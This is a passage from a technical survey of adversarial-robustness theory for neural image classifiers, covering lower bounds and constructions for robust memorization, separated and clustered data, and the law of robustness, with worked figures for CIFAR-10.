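They also proved that, for any width k below d, there are data sets that no network of that width can fit robustly once ρ exceeds 4,832 · n^(−2/k), however deep it is. A network of fixed width, such as the lookup table of Vardi and colleagues, must therefore lose robustness as n grows. The large constant makes this limit very weak in practice, since it does not restrict networks of width 12 until n exceeds about 10²².

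### The width of the first layer

Kim and colleagues studied how the required number of parameters changes over the whole range of ρ. Their stronger lower bound comes from a data set with one training point at the origin and d points with the opposite label, one at distance 1 along each axis. The separation between the classes is 1, so the robustness radius is ρ/2.

The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix with m rows, where m is the layer's width, and everything later in the network depends only on the result. If m is less than d, the changes to the input that don't affect this result form a subspace with at least d − m dimensions. If one of these changes moved a point in the ball around the origin to a point in the ball around an axis point, the network would classify both points the same way and get one wrong.

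The changes that lead from the first ball to the second fill a ball of radius ρ around the axis point. The subspace must therefore stay at least ρ away from every axis point. But the squared distances from the d axis points to a subspace of this size add up to at most m, so at least one of them is no more than m/d. Hence ρ² ≤ m/d, or

m ≥ ρ²d.

A single unit that sums all the coordinates separates the two classes perfectly. However, it is robust only up to ρ = 1/√d, about 0.018 in the example, which is exactly the inequality's limit for a width of 1.

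The same argument works on fewer axes when there are fewer than d + 1 training points, and any points beyond d + 1 can go far from the others. In general, the first layer needs a width of at least ρ² times the smaller of n − 1 and d. Each of its units has d input weights, so once n exceeds d the network has at least ρ²d² parameters. At ρ = 0.5, the example requires a width of 768 and about 2.4 million parameters in the first layer alone. Neither figure depends on an unspecified constant.

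Extra depth cannot make up for a first layer that is too narrow, although in ordinary memorization depth can replace almost all of the width. The width requirement is even stricter for l-infinity changes. Kim and colleagues proved that for every ρ above ½, the first layer must be at least as wide as the smaller of n − 1 and d, which is 3,072 units in the example.

### The bound from VC dimension

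Their other lower bound refines the argument of Gao and colleagues. It starts with k of the axis points and an arbitrary labelling of them. One training point has coordinate +1 on the axes of the positive points, −1 on the axes of the negative points and 0 everywhere else. The other training point is its exact opposite and has the other label. They are 2√k apart, so the radius is ρ√k. Each axis point is √(k − 1) away from the training point that shares its label, and the ball around that training point reaches it if

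k ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²).

Fitting two training points robustly therefore fixes the labels of k other points, and n/2 such pairs fix the labels of kn/2 points. The VC dimension must be at least of order n/(1 − ρ²), so p must be at least of order √(n/(1 − ρ²)).

As ρ grows, this bound rises from √n to √(nd), the bound of Li and colleagues. It reaches √(nd) at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), which is about 0.9998 in 3,072 dimensions, when balls with different labels almost touch. At ρ = 0.5 the bound is about 258, hardly more than the 224 for ordinary memorization.

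The 2.4 million parameters from the width bound include any zeros in the first layer. A wide layer could consist mostly of zeros, so if we count only non-zero parameters, we are left with the much weaker bound from VC dimension. The number of parameters that robustness provably requires at moderate ρ therefore depends heavily on whether zeros are included.

### Constructions for three ranges of ρ

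Kim and colleagues also built networks that fit any n points robustly. The sizes below leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the d weights needed to read the input.

| Robustness ratio | Parameters that suffice | Error inside the balls |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | None |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · √ρ | Arbitrarily small, but not zero |
| From there to 1 | n · d² · ρ⁴ | None |

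All three constructions rely on projecting the data into m dimensions. A suitable projection multiplies the distances between training points by roughly √(m/d), but a ball of radius ε keeps that radius. Balls with different labels stay apart if ρ is at most about 0.4 · √(m/d), so a larger ρ requires a larger m.

For the smallest ρ, projecting the data to a number of dimensions proportional to log n is enough. The network divides the projected space into a grid of numbered cells, placed so that every ball lies well inside a cell and no cell contains balls with different labels. It then memorizes the label for each cell number with the lookup table of Vardi and colleagues. Since every point in a ball has the same cell number, fitting the data robustly takes the same order of magnitude of parameters as fitting it without robustness.

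In the example, this range ends at a ρ of about 7 in 100 million, which is too small to matter for stored images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55.4 apart, so half the separation is at most 27.7 and the radius is at most 0.000002. This is smaller than any change that can be made to a stored image, since changing one value by one brightness step has a length of about 0.004.

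In the middle range, some balls inevitably cross the edges of cells. The network divides the training points into groups and memorizes one group at a time, shifting the grid so that the current group's balls lie inside cells. Balls from other groups may still cross an edge, where the cell number should jump. But a ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network can give wrong answers in a thin layer along the edge. Increasing the network's slope makes this layer as thin as desired.

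Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the chance that a random point in a ball gets the wrong label. However small this chance is, an adversary can search for the thin layer instead of choosing points at random, so a training point could still count as an adversarial error. Similarly, the rare errors on the concentric spheres lay close to typical points. The error disappears if the network can also use threshold units, whose output can jump. With ReLU units alone, the best known construction without any error in this range is from Egosi and colleagues and takes about n parameters.

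For larger ρ, the network projects the data into a number of dimensions proportional to ρ²d and then applies the construction of Yu and colleagues. This takes about n layers, each with a number of weights proportional to (ρ²d)², so the total number of weights is proportional to nd²ρ⁴. About ndρ² of these weights are non-zero, or 38 million in the example at ρ = 0.5.

### The gap that remains

With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the formulas give the following sizes, including zero weights.

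| ρ | Minimum width of the first layer | Parameters needed, at least | Parameters in the known construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 95,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 768 | 2.4 million | 30 billion |
| 0.9 | 2,489 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

The required width is known up to constants and logarithmic factors, since the construction's width is also proportional to ρ²d. The total number of parameters is much less certain. At ρ = 0.5, the construction uses 12,500 times as many parameters as the lower bound requires, because the bound includes only the first layer while the construction has about n layers of similar width. Nobody has proved that so many wide layers are necessary, and Kim and colleagues leave the true number as an open problem.

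The last column also greatly understates the size of such a network. The proof projects the data only if ρ is below a third and d is at least 600 log n (about 6,500 here), and otherwise uses the full-width construction. The l-infinity version of that network, with 9,217 units in each of about 100,000 layers, would have roughly 8 trillion weights.

### Real data and trained networks

Both lower bounds describe worst cases. The width bound needs training points spread along all d axes at equal distances from the origin, and photographs are much less varied. Prach and Lampert found that 512 directions accounted for 98% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If all the training points lay exactly in a 512-dimensional subspace, the first layer could project onto it without bringing any two points closer together, and 512 would replace 3,072 in the calculation for the later layers. Real training sets do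 seem easier to fit. Schmidt and colleagues' wide residual network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack with far fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Even when a network is large enough to fit the training data robustly, the right weights may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two layers of width 2 can robustly fit a given data set, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every data set unless P equals NP. Their own large network avoids this difficulty because an algorithm can compute its weights directly from the training points in polynomial time. Neither result covers gradient descent on a network of ordinary size.

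Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training with gradient descent, applied to a sufficiently wide network, reaches a low loss on the training points under the attack used in training. A stronger attack could still find errors. The required width can also be impractically large. For one kind of two-layer network, it grows at least as fast as (1/t)^(d+1), where t is the target loss and d is the input dimension. With t = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this is 10 to the power 3,073, ignoring constant factors.

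None of these bounds covers new inputs. The network of Yu and colleagues is built to classify inputs correctly within the balls around its training points, but a new photograph will usually lie outside all of them. Prach and Lampert's networks fitted their training images robustly but did much worse on test images. A network that is also robust on new inputs may have to be far larger. Li and colleagues proved that in the worst case its size must grow exponentially with d.

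## Well-separated classes: a robust classifier exists, but a network may need exponential size or training may miss it

A classifier can fit training images robustly only if images of different classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in four data sets, including Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest l-infinity distances and the robustness ratio ρ for the training images.

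| Data set | Attack radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Since ρ is below 1 in every row, some classifier fits each training set robustly. On MNIST, ρ rises to 0.81 at a radius of 0.3 and to 1.09 at 0.4, where no classifier can fit every training image robustly. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that a change of 0.4 often turns one digit into another.

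### From separation to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier with no standard error and no adversarial error. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible input of each class and chooses the closest class.

An input of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so its own class is still less than r away and every other class is more than r away. The classifier picks the nearest class, so its answer is still y. The distances divided by r have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so the classifier comes from a smooth function. Unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, it uses every possible input of a class, not just the training examples.

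Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on images. Their proof does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because that theorem concerns classes that overlap.

However, the table gives distances between collected images, and the proof requires distances between whole classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain none. That is weak evidence in high dimensions, where samples lie far apart even if the classes overlap completely. For example, if 50,000 images each consisted of 3,072 random values between 0 and 1 and were labeled by coin flips, the smallest distance between images with different labels would almost certainly exceed 0.9, over four times the figure for CIFAR-10. Yet no classifier could do better than chance on new images. People rarely see a different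 object after such small changes to a photograph, which is better evidence that the classes are separated.

### Why trained networks fall short

Even if a perfect classifier exists, trained networks fall far short of it. Yang and colleagues trained networks by several methods and attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They also estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant by searching near each test image for the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

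| Training | Standard error | Adversarial error, training images | Adversarial error, test images | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.2% | 100% | 100% | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 19.3% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 16.5% | 6.6% | 56.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 15.5% | 8.8% | 51.4% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 15.3% | 21.2% | 47.7% | 8 |

The robust networks are much smoother than the ordinary one, but smoothness alone does not guarantee low adversarial error. Gradient regularization, which penalises steep changes in the loss, produced almost the same Lipschitz constant as adversarial training but 22 points more adversarial error. The adversarially trained network's main weakness was on new images, where its adversarial error was about 50 points higher than on training images.

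Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it lowered the standard error from 16.5% to 14.8% but not the adversarial error. On SVHN, it lowered both errors for every robust method tested. With one setting of TRADES, the standard error fell from 8.2% to 5.9% and the adversarial error from 45.6% to 37.6%.

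Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods. They built proof-of-concept networks that were accurate and robust on some of the data sets, and infer that neural networks can represent such classifiers. Li and colleagues doubt that networks of practical size can do so in general.

### Why the network may have to be exponentially large

Suppose we know only that two classes in the d-dimensional unit cube are at least a distance s apart. Li and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a ReLU network needs on the order of s^(−d/2) parameters (ignoring smaller factors) to classify them without error, even with no adversary. Photographs are clearly easier to classify than this worst case, because networks of moderate size classify them accurately. Cases where ordinary classification is easy are therefore more relevant, and they also proved that robustness can require exponential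 size even when a flat surface separates the classes.

Their construction places points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K evenly spaced values per coordinate and a spacing of at least s. This gives N = K^(d−1) points, each with an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for label +1 and slightly below ½ for label −1. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate makes no standard errors, and a learner can find a good one from a number of examples proportional to d.

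An adversary can erase the one coordinate that reveals the label, as in the constructions of Nakkiran and of Prach and Lampert, here by setting it to ½. This works at any radius, because the coordinate's offset from ½ can be made smaller than the radius. The grid keeps the classes apart, so a robust classifier exists, but it has to compute an arbitrary label from the grid position alone.

To count parameters, suppose that for every labelling of the grid some network with p parameters is perfectly robust. A single larger network with about p³ parameters can imitate all of these networks. It can therefore produce every labelling of the N points at height ½, so its VC dimension is at least N. But the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its number of parameters, in this case p⁶. Hence p must be at least about

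N^(1/6) = K^((d−1)/6).

With d = 3,072 and s = 0.2, close to the smallest distance in CIFAR-10, K is 5 and the bound is roughly 10³⁵⁸.

The network size required is still exponential in d when some errors are allowed. Suppose that for each of the 2^N labellings of the grid, some network is right on at least 0.9N points. Li and colleagues count the sets of N/2 points that the networks label entirely correctly, and find that at least one such set receives 1.26^N different labellings. This requires the larger network's VC dimension to be at least 0.05N, so the number of parameters must be exponential in d. The result extends to any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

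Li and colleagues conjecture that this kind of limit, rather than the training algorithm, explains the high adversarial error of real image classifiers. The theorem shows only that some labelling of the grid is this hard, and the labels of photographs have patterns that almost all grid labellings lack.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The bound also changes if the data lie on a smooth surface with only k dimensions. Li and colleagues proved that the exponent in the sufficient size is then proportional to k log d instead of d. This result assumes that the adversary stays on the surface too, which ordinary attacks on images do not. They also proved that, in the worst case, the network needs at least about

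(s√(d/k))^(−k/2)

parameters, so exponential growth remains but k replaces d in the exponent.

This lower bound restricts network size only if s√(d/k) is below 1. Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10 has about 28 underlying dimensions. With k = 28 and s = 0.212, s√(d/k) is about 2.2, so the bound permits a network of any size and does not show that CIFAR-10 needs an enormous one. If s were 0.02, the bound would be about 3 billion parameters, ignoring constants.

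### Networks that are robust only around their training images

Adversarially trained networks often have low adversarial error on training images but high adversarial error on test images, which researchers call robust overfitting. Their standard error on test images can still be fairly low. Li and Li (2023) showed in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that a network of moderate size can have all three properties.

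Their construction starts with an accurate but fragile network. Within a distance ε of each training point, it replaces the network's output with that point's label. This takes about nd extra parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10. The standard error stays low and the adversarial error on training points falls to zero, but new inputs are as vulnerable as before. Protecting them may take exponentially many parameters, as on the grid. A network of limited size can therefore satisfy the objective of adversarial training without becoming robust on new inputs.

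Li and Li also proved that adversarial training can end at such a classifier. In their model of an image, one patch contains a fixed pattern of length α, multiplied by the label, and the other patches contain random noise. The adversary may change only the pattern's strength, by almost α. The network first learns the pattern well enough to classify unaltered inputs. Altered training inputs contain almost none of the pattern, so the network then learns little more of the pattern and instead memorises the noise in those inputs. New inputs have different noise, so the adversarial error on them is at least about 50%.

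In this model, a single filter aligned with the pattern would classify every altered input correctly, so capacity is not the obstacle. In a small simulation, the trained network had a standard error of 1.5%, no adversarial error on its 20 training inputs and an adversarial error of 82.5% on new ones. But the simulated adversary could erase the pattern completely, so no classifier could have had an adversarial error below 50%.

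Li and Li did find a shortage of capacity on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. Adversarial training made their smaller convolutional networks give every image the same label, although ordinary training worked at the same size. Networks 12 and 16 times the original size robustly fitted more than 99% of the training images.

### Clustered data: a small robust network that training misses

A small network can represent the robust rule on clustered data, whereas no network of practical size can on the grid. But ordinary training on clustered data provably produces a fragile network, however wide it is. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) for attacks on training points that are nearly at right angles to one another. Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the result in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) to new inputs drawn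 from k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and each class contains a substantial share of the clusters.

For example, take d = 10,000 and 100 clusters, half in each class, with centres exactly at right angles and no noise. The centres have length 100 and are about 141 apart. A robust two-layer network needs only one hidden unit per cluster. The unit for centre μ computes

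ReLU(4μ·x/d − 2),

which is 2 at its own centre and 0 at all the others. The network adds the units of one class and subtracts those of the other. A change shorter than 50 can neither switch off the correct unit nor switch on a wrong one. With noise and slightly correlated centres, Frei and colleagues guarantee a radius of at least √d/8.

Training finds a much less robust network. An adversary can subtract a little of every centre in the input's own class and add a little of every centre in the other class. Frei and colleagues proved that such a change, with a length of order √(d/k), reverses the network's answer on almost all inputs. In the example, a change of length 10 is enough to reverse the answer of a network that weights all the centres equally. The change moves the input by only 1 along each centre's direction, but the network adds up all 100 effects. The same change works on every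 input, with its sign reversed for the other class.

### Why training averages over the clusters

Training with the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, keeps increasing the weights after every training point is classified correctly. The direction of the weights approaches a solution to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Strictly, the limit only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for a solution, and the theorems cover every such limit. This objective concerns the network's output, not the distance an input must move to be misclassified.

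A network that averages can reach the required scores with only one hidden unit per class, whose weights point towards the sum of that class's centres. The robust network needs a separate unit for every cluster, each with a large negative threshold. In the example, when both networks are scaled to give the same scores, half the sum of the squared weights is about 0.14 for the averaging network and about 100 for the robust one.

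A gradient step adds to each hidden unit's weights a multiple of every training input that activates the unit. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, when training starts from very small random weights, each unit's weights end up close to an equal mixture of all the cluster centres in its class. The proof fixes the second layer and requires the input dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is 10 billion for ten clusters. But they saw the same averaging in experiments with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

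For this setting, the theorem confirmed a conjecture that Min and Vidal (2024) made in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* They had also calculated the distance at which each kind of network fails when the noise is small. Scaled to the example, the averaging network fails at a distance of 10, and a network with one unit per cluster and a modified activation fails at about 71. No classifier could do better than the second network, because 71 is about half the distance between centres.

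### Changing the activation, the labels or the training

Min and Vidal propose raising each unit's ReLU output to a power, with a suitable rescaling. Squaring, for example, reduces a response of 1% of the maximum to 0.01%, so an adversary gains little by slightly activating many wrong units. The change also makes units align with single clusters during training. Min and Vidal supported this claim with partial proofs and experiments, and Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, credit them with a proof for training in infinitely small steps.

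Even when training converges to a robust solution, it can do so very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The decision boundary approaches the ideal position, 0, but for almost every initialization its distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. At that rate, the boundary takes about a million steps to get half as far from 0 as it was after 1,000.

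Finer labels also help. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if the training labels identify the cluster instead of just the class, ordinary gradient descent learns one centre per unit, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order √d. The labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, because an averaging network can also fit them, but gradient descent does not produce such a network.

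On real images, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels told the groups apart more robustly than one trained on just the two group labels, and they found the same for odd and even digits on MNIST. Training on ten labels is still far from enough for robustness, since ordinary ten-class networks on CIFAR-10 have an adversarial error close to 100% at the usual radii.

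Recent proofs about adversarial training cover simpler cases. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that an adversarially trained linear classifier approaches the direction with the largest robust margin. Such a classifier would not solve the clustered example, where no linear classifier can withstand input changes with l2 norm above 10.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer on patch data with one pattern per class. They proved that adversarial training can achieve low adversarial error on new inputs if the pattern is strong enough relative to the noise and the radius is not too large. Their guarantee weakens as the radius approaches the length of the pattern, where Li and Li proved that robust overfitting occurs. Neither of the 2026 theorems covers classes made of many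 clusters, so they leave open whether adversarial training would find the network with one unit per cluster.

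## The law of robustness: parameters needed to fit noisy data smoothly

The grid of Li and colleagues shows how large a robust network may have to be when the data are as difficult as possible. The law of robustness concerns ordinary random data with noisy labels. It is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits such labels closely, and it implies that fitting noise with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it at all. (The bounds on robust memorization also limit the size of networks that fit their training data, but they hold for the worst data set, not for a typical one.)

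In what follows, inputs have a length of about 1, labels lie between −1 and +1, and distances are l2.

### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with labels of −1 or +1 chosen by coin flips. They conjectured that any two-layer network with k hidden units that fits all the labels almost certainly has

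Lipschitz constant ≥ c√(n/k),

where c is a constant.

Some smooth function always fits these labels, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.41 apart. With one hidden unit per training point, a network can represent such a function. The unit for point xᵢ with label yᵢ computes

10yᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9),

which equals yᵢ at xᵢ and zero at every other training point. No two units are active in the same place on the sphere, so the whole network is no steeper than one unit and its Lipschitz constant is at most 10.

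Earlier work had shown that a much smaller network, with about n/d units, can also fit the labels. The conjecture implies that a network of this size has a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Ignoring constants, a network that fits 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions could have 50,000 units and a Lipschitz constant of 1, or 16 units and a Lipschitz constant of 55.

For sizes in between, Bubeck and colleagues built networks in which each unit handles n/k points with the same label. These networks get smoother as k grows, but their Lipschitz constant is of order (n/k) · log d, well above the conjectured optimum of √(n/k). Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about equal to d. They also trained networks on random data and recorded the steepest gradient they could find. As d increased, this gradient stayed roughly constant when k was n, but grew in proportion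 to √d when k was 10n/d.

### The general theorem and its proof

A two-layer network with k units has about kd parameters, so √(n/k) is the same as √(nd/p). Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that the law in this form holds for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. It compares the model's mean squared error on the training data with the noise level σ², the average variance of the label once the input is known. No function can have a lower mean squared error than σ² on new inputs. As Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restates the theorem, a model whose training error is at least γ below the noise level must, with high probability, have

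Lipschitz constant ≥ γ√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof is easiest to follow for coin-flip labels, where the noise level is 1. Expanding the square gives

training error = 1 − 2 · (average of yᵢf(xᵢ)) + (average of f(xᵢ)²).

The last term is never negative, so a training error of 1 − γ requires f to correlate with the noise, with the average of yᵢf(xᵢ) at least γ/2.

Take a single function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. Isoperimetry, the property behind the bound for the concentric spheres, makes such a function nearly constant on high-dimensional data:

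P[ |f(X) − mean of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

For normally distributed inputs with variance 1/d in every direction, c = 1. The function typically deviates from its mean by about L/√d. The mean does not help to fit the labels, since about half of them are +1 and half are −1. The deviations have no relation to the labels either, so they mostly cancel, and their average over n examples is only about L/√(nd). The probability that this average reaches γ/2 is at most about

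exp(−c₁γ²nd/L²)

for some constant c₁.

Training picks f after seeing the data, so the proof must cover every function that training could pick. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one correlates with the noise is at most N times the chance for one. It stays small unless

ln N ≥ c₁γ²nd/L².

A network with p weights of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so ln N is at most about 22p. Rearranging gives a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ√(nd/p). If the weights can be any real number, the proof covers the weight space with a fine grid and checks only the functions whose weights lie on the grid, since every other function is close to one of them.

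The factor d comes from isoperimetry. In higher dimensions, a smooth function varies less over the data, so a family must contain many more functions before one of them happens to match the noise. The law therefore depends on how many functions are available to the model, and a parameter count can miss some of them. Peter says that Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extended the law to sparse networks by also counting the information about the data contained in the positions of the zero weights.

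### What happens without the conditions

The theorem assumes label noise because, without it, the true function might be smooth and easy to represent. The bound is also proportional to γ, which cannot exceed the noise level. If the true label depends only on the input and 1% of the labels are flipped at random, the noise level is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04. The lower bound is then at most 4% of its value for coin-flip labels. This reduction is relevant to photographs because most of them have a correct label, which leaves little label noise.

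The weights must also be bounded, but the bound can be large. The number of grid points grows with the range of the weights, and a range polynomial in n, d and p adds only a logarithmic factor. Without a bound, even one parameter can be enough, because it can index an infinite list of smooth functions, one of which fits the data. Shmalo (2026) notes in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* that Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

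Shmalo proved that two-layer networks cannot escape in this way if their activation is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. For k units of this kind, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order

γ√( n / (k · log(knd/γ)) ),

however large the weights are. This confirms the 2020 conjecture for these activations, up to one logarithm.

The proof works because each ReLU unit bends the function along one flat surface. Once units that share a surface are merged, almost every point on a surface lies on no other, so no other unit can cancel the bend there. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L, which limits the size of each bend. Any such function therefore has a representation with bounded weights, even if the original network's weights were enormous, and the counting argument applies to that representation. Smooth activations are harder because two nearly identical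 units with huge, opposite output weights can add up to a function with a small slope. For these activations, the conjecture remains open at most widths.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes isoperimetry, the most restrictive condition. For inputs from any bounded region, Peter gives their lower bounds as order γ√(n/p) for models with p bounded parameters and order γn^(1/d) for any function. The first bound no longer includes the factor d, so it rules out a smooth fit only for models with fewer than about n parameters. The second hardly exceeds γ for images, since n^(1/d) is 1.004 when n is 50,000 and d is 3,072.

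Isoperimetry requires the probability of a large deviation to fall as quickly as for a normal distribution. This excludes some ordinary cases, such as inputs whose coordinates independently follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Peter proved that the original rate holds under a weaker assumption, that these probabilities fall exponentially, as long as the number of parameters p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For larger models, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant shrinks in proportion to 1/p instead of 1/√p. In very high dimensions, the bound then permits a smooth fit with about n√d parameters instead of nd. Peter also constructed distributions for which the weaker rate is the true one, but only for models with more than 268 million times as many parameters as examples.

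### The law at the size of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 pixel values per image, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for three model sizes, both for d = 3,072 and for the 28 underlying dimensions that Prach and Lampert estimated.

| Parameters | 3,072 dimensions | 28 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |

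These figures leave out the constants, which make a large difference. For 10 million parameters, the explicit version of the theorem in Peter's paper gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of less than 0.004, even with coin-flip labels. Any function that takes the values −1 and +1 at points 1.41 apart already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.41, so this bound adds nothing at this size. The law describes how the required smoothness and size grow together, but it does not give a usable minimum size for a CIFAR-10 network.

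The smaller dimension is more appropriate. Suppose images vary in only k directions, and equally in each. To have a length of about 1, they must vary by about 1/√k per direction. A function with Lipschitz constant L can then deviate from its mean by about L/√k, which is more than L/√d, so fewer functions are needed to match the noise, and k replaces d in the proof. With k = 28, nk is only 1.4 million, less than the roughly 11 million parameters in a ResNet-18. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so the right value of k is uncertain.

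Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law's predicted parameter count, nd, would be about 1 to 10 million. That range spans a factor of ten, and most of the improvement happened below its lower end. The experiments also used l-infinity changes and measured accuracy on test images, while the law concerns l2 smoothness and training error. The jump is nearer to the 60,000 parameters given by the old rule of thumb of one parameter per training example, so the comparison is weak evidence that the law explains the results.

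### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant of a network's scores does not determine how robust its answers are. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the constant by 10 and changes no label. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used the mean distance from an input to the decision boundary. They considered a finite family of classifiers and set p = ln N, where N is the size of the family and p is at least n. If a classifier's training error is at least γ below the lowest standard error in the family, then, for high-dimensional inputs, its mean distance to the boundary is at most of order

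(1/γ)√(p/(nd)).

With p = n, this is of order 1/√d, or about 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions if we ignore constants and set γ to 1. A mean distance of order 1 requires p of order nd. For networks with real-valued weights, they proved a similar bound on the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, a ratio that never exceeds the mean distance.

More parameters can increase the distance from inputs to the decision boundary only in certain cases. If the data is isoperimetric and the classifier gives each label to a substantial share of inputs, most inputs lie within order 1/√d of the boundary, however many parameters the classifier has. On such data, the mean distance can be much larger only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label and makes exceptions around individual training points, which would make it useless on new inputs. A classifier can be useful and still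 keep inputs far from its boundary if the classes form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues note that their theorem extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which include this case.

They also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at widths from 128 to 2,048, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared fitted at least 99% of the training labels. As width increased, the measured distance to the boundary rose and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar pattern. Networks of threshold units on MNIST behaved the same way, although their scores jump and so have no finite Lipschitz constant.

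The law would lead us to expect this pattern, but the experiments did not test whether the required size grows with n and d. The fully connected networks also classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the mean distance to the boundary includes the misclassified images. A mean distance also does not determine the adversarial error. Suppose one classifier has every input at distance 1 from its boundary, and another has half at distance 0.1 and half at 1.9. Both have a mean distance of 1, but at a radius of 0.5 the boundary error is zero for the first and as high as 50% for the second.

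### From smoothness to adversarial error

A small Lipschitz constant L guarantees robustness on the training data. If a function equals the label, +1 or −1, at every training point, its sign cannot change within a distance of 1/L of any of those points. A large Lipschitz constant removes this guarantee but does not mean that adversarial examples exist. The rule that solves the concentric spheres jumps from one label to the other, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite, but the jump lies in the gap between the spheres, where there are no inputs. Two of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were about equally smooth but differed greatly in robustness.

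Robustness to the usual attacks also requires much less smoothness than a Lipschitz constant of 1. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so after subtracting the average image, a typical image has a length of about 14. The usual l2 radius of 0.5 is 3.6% of that length, and a Lipschitz constant of 28 guarantees robustness at that radius on images the function fits exactly. Setting √(nd/p) to 28 gives about 200,000 parameters, even with all 3,072 dimensions. The figure of 154 million parameters, for a Lipschitz constant of 1, corresponds to an adversary who can change an image by as much as its own length.

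Bubeck and Sellke described the connection between the law and robustness on new inputs as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a start by comparing adversarial losses, with the squared error as the loss. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lε within the perturbation radius, so

adversarial training loss ≤ (√(training error) + Lε)².

A smooth model that fits noise looks more robust in training than it is, because its adversarial loss on new inputs is at least the noise level. For example, with coin-flip labels, a training error of 0.25, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the adversarial loss is at most 0.49 on the training data and at least 1 on new data.

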